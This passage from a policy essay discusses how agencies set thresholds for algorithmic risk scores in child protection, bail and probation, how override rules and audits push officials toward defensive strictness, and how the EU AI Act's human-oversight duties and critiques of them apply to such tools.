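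Suppose a county receives 10,000 reports of child abuse a year and scores them from 1 to 20, with 500 families at each score. If staff must investigate every family that scores 18 or more, they will investigate at least 1,500 families a year. Lowering the threshold to 16 raises that minimum to 2,500, even though no family has become more dangerous.

The county could publish the line and the amount of harm it expects among families below that line. If 2 per cent of the 8,500 families below a line of 18 will have a child seriously hurt within a year, the county should expect about 170 such cases even if every screener follows the policy. After such a case, the director could say that the county chose the line knowing this, instead of leaving the screener to explain why she closed the call.

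Kentucky is the best test of this approach because its legislature used its own authority to support release, although it did not publish an expected number of crimes. The immigration agency used the same power against release when it removed that option from its tool, and it left its officers to infer what their managers wanted. Whoever controls the cut-off can make decisions stricter as easily as more lenient, which is a reason to set it in public.

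It is less clear that openness would protect an individual official. Ozer and colleagues found that respondents did not blame a judge less for following an algorithm, but they did not test a policy that elected politicians had adopted. Publishing a threshold also makes it easier to criticize. After a death, "the county expected 170 of these" could become the headline, and politicians might lower the threshold and keep it low.

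Liu and colleagues warn that front-line officials may ignore a tool if they disagree with its goals. They cite a large randomised pilot in which employment caseworkers mostly disregarded a tool's suggestions about which programme would help each jobseeker.

If officials follow advice to be strict too readily, the tool could also give that advice less often. McLaughlin and Spiess show that the best cutoff for a recommendation generally differs from the best cutoff for a machine that decides by itself. In the two-clue example, however, if officials fear defying strict advice, the tool should only reduce the share of cases in which it gives that advice from 50 to 48 per cent, and the average loss barely changes.

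### Rules for overrides

Some rules make only one kind of override difficult. If an agency requires a written explanation for lenient overrides but not for strict ones, strictness becomes the easier choice. The obvious remedy is to require an explanation and a manager's approval for both.

Federal probation already requires a manager to approve discretionary overrides, yet 98 per cent of these overrides raise the person's risk level. A likely reason is that managers face the same pressure to avoid blame as officers. Immigration supervisors overruled releases, which also shows that requiring a second approval can make decisions stricter.

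Approval would be a better check if managers also had to answer for needless strictness. For example, an agency could give each unit a fixed number of places at the highest level of supervision. A manager who approved an upward override would then have to move someone else down. This might work better than a limit on overrides, which some pretrial officers in Virginia found a way around. But a unit with an unusually risky caseload could run out of places.

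Officials could give more useful reasons for overriding a tool. Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that a tool can draw on more past cases than any official, while an official may know things about the present case that are missing from the tool's data. They call deciding when to follow the tool "the override problem", and warn against aiming for the highest possible rate of compliance. An agency could therefore use the override form to ask what the official knows that the score does not already count. More than half of the reasons federal officers gave for discretionary overrides would not answer that question.

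The form for overriding a score has to be short. If an override takes an hour and following the score takes a minute, busy officials will follow scores they know are wrong.

#### Recording a first judgment

Agencies could also require officials to write down a provisional decision before they see the score. Officials would have to think about the case unaided, and agencies could later measure how often the score changed decisions and whether the changes improved them.

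Courts can ask judges to record their predictions about defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a study in which judges in Essex County, New Jersey, recorded how likely they thought 960 defendants were to reoffend. Twenty years later, the correlation between their predictions and what happened was only about 0.2, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The study did not test whether recording a prediction improved the judges' decisions.

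Recording officials' first judgments before they see the score could also make them more defensive. Suppose a screener writes "investigate", sees a low score and changes her mind. If the child is later hurt, the file will show that she was worried and closed the call anyway. If she writes "close", sees a high score and sends an investigator, nobody is likely to complain. So she has a reason to change her decision only when the score favours investigating. The agency could reduce this problem by keeping first judgments out of the case file and using them only for research and training, if the law allows.

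### Reviewing strict decisions as well as disasters

Agencies usually hold an inquiry after someone dies, but seldom after a needless detention or investigation. Regular audits of strict decisions would increase the blame officials face for needless ones. In the earlier example from Albright's model, half of the defendants could not pay bail. A detention brought the judge 1 unit of trouble and a bad release brought 10, so the judge was strict above a risk of 0.5 × 1 / 10, or 5 per cent. If audits raised the trouble from a detention to 2 units, the cut-off would rise to 0.5 × 2 / 10, or 10 per cent. Halving the trouble from a bad release would have the same effect.

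An auditor can't know whether a particular detained person would have behaved well if released, but can estimate what share of a group would have by comparing strict and lenient judges who hear similar cases. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that in New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges had a release rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of those released offend or miss court. A strict judge releases 55 of a similar 100, and 8 of those do so. The lenient judge's 25 extra releases led to 4 more cases of misconduct, a rate of 16 per cent. The court can ask whether a 16 per cent risk justifies detention. This method works only if cases reach judges more or less at random, and a real comparison would need thousands of cases.

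Other signs of needless strictness are easier to count. A child-protection agency could check how often courts quickly return the children it removes, and a probation office could list the low-risk people it has placed under the highest level of supervision. But audits can also make officials overcorrect. Like the tennis umpires who called more balls in, officials may move towards whichever mistake now causes them less trouble. An agency therefore has to decide how much each mistake matters before it starts counting them.

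#### Judging the decision by what the official knew

A release can be reasonable and still end in a crime. If the risk is 5 per cent, one in 20 such releases will end that way, and that case may have looked no different from the other 19. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess note that people who evaluate judges are not supposed to consider outcomes, but may still see a judge's reasoning differently once they know how the case ended.

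After a release ends badly, an agency could remove the outcome from the case file, mix the file with those of similar cases that ended well, and ask experienced staff what they would have done. If most would have released the person, the official made a decision that colleagues would defend. If few would have, the agency has evidence that the decision was a mistake, and that evidence doesn't depend on hindsight.

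Reviewing officials' reasoning rather than outcomes might reassure caseworkers and parole officers, who may face a disciplinary panel. It would do less for an elected judge, because voters will know the outcome. Reviews of reasoning alone can also reward officials for writing impressive files, so an agency should also track each official's results over many cases, counting both kinds of error. The experiments in which accountability reduced automation bias tracked results this way.

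### What the law demands

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, including some used in asylum and criminal proceedings. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires developers to build these systems so that the people responsible can oversee them effectively and can disregard, override or reverse their output. The systems must also help these people stay alert to what the Act calls automation bias, the danger of trusting the output too readily.

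These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. They will start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as criminal proceedings. Older systems will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same law weakened another safeguard, so organisations that use AI must now support their staff's understanding of it rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

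Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, identify several weaknesses in the duty. Developers must make awareness of the bias possible, but nobody has to show that over-reliance has fallen. The duty falls on the developer, although the agency controls working conditions that can cause the bias. It is also hard to enforce, because a regulator would have to prove that someone relied on the system too much, even though the right decision may be unknown. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) also finds that ordinary compliance tests are poorly suited to this duty. It lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries with similar but less specific rules.

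Making officials aware that they may over-trust a tool would not help much with defensive decisions, because officials can follow a score without trusting it. A parole officer may privately disagree with a high score but follow it because she could lose her job if she ignores it and the parolee commits a serious crime. Any legal right she has to override the score doesn't protect her from that.

#### Does human oversight legitimise bad tools?

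In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiments with Chen, examines 41 such policies and argues that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the tools cause. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, quotes a similar warning that too many people treat oversight as a "panacea".

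The best argument for human oversight is that it sometimes works. Allegheny's screeners often departed from scores that a software fault had made wrong. Lee and colleagues, summarising Cheng and colleagues, report that the screeners' judgment also cut the gap between investigation rates for black and white children from 20 per cent under the algorithm alone to 9 per cent. A law that guarantees someone the power to override a score at least makes such corrections possible. No official could override the score that barred the prisoner in Louisiana from seeking parole.

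But the same summary includes failures. Albright found that Kentucky judges overrode recommendations to release black defendants more often than recommendations to release comparable white defendants. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

The reply therefore shows that human oversight can be useful, but it doesn't answer Green's objection to treating oversight as sufficient. Allegheny's screeners had the caller's account, access to the original records and, in many cases, experience from before the tool was introduced, but a law can require a human decision-maker without ensuring that they have any of these.

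Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that their form of oversight works, and win public approval before they adopt the tool. An agency could gather some of that evidence with a test like the one suggested earlier for AI-drafted notes. Staff would review closed cases in which some scores had been deliberately set too high or too low, and the agency would count how many of each kind they corrected.
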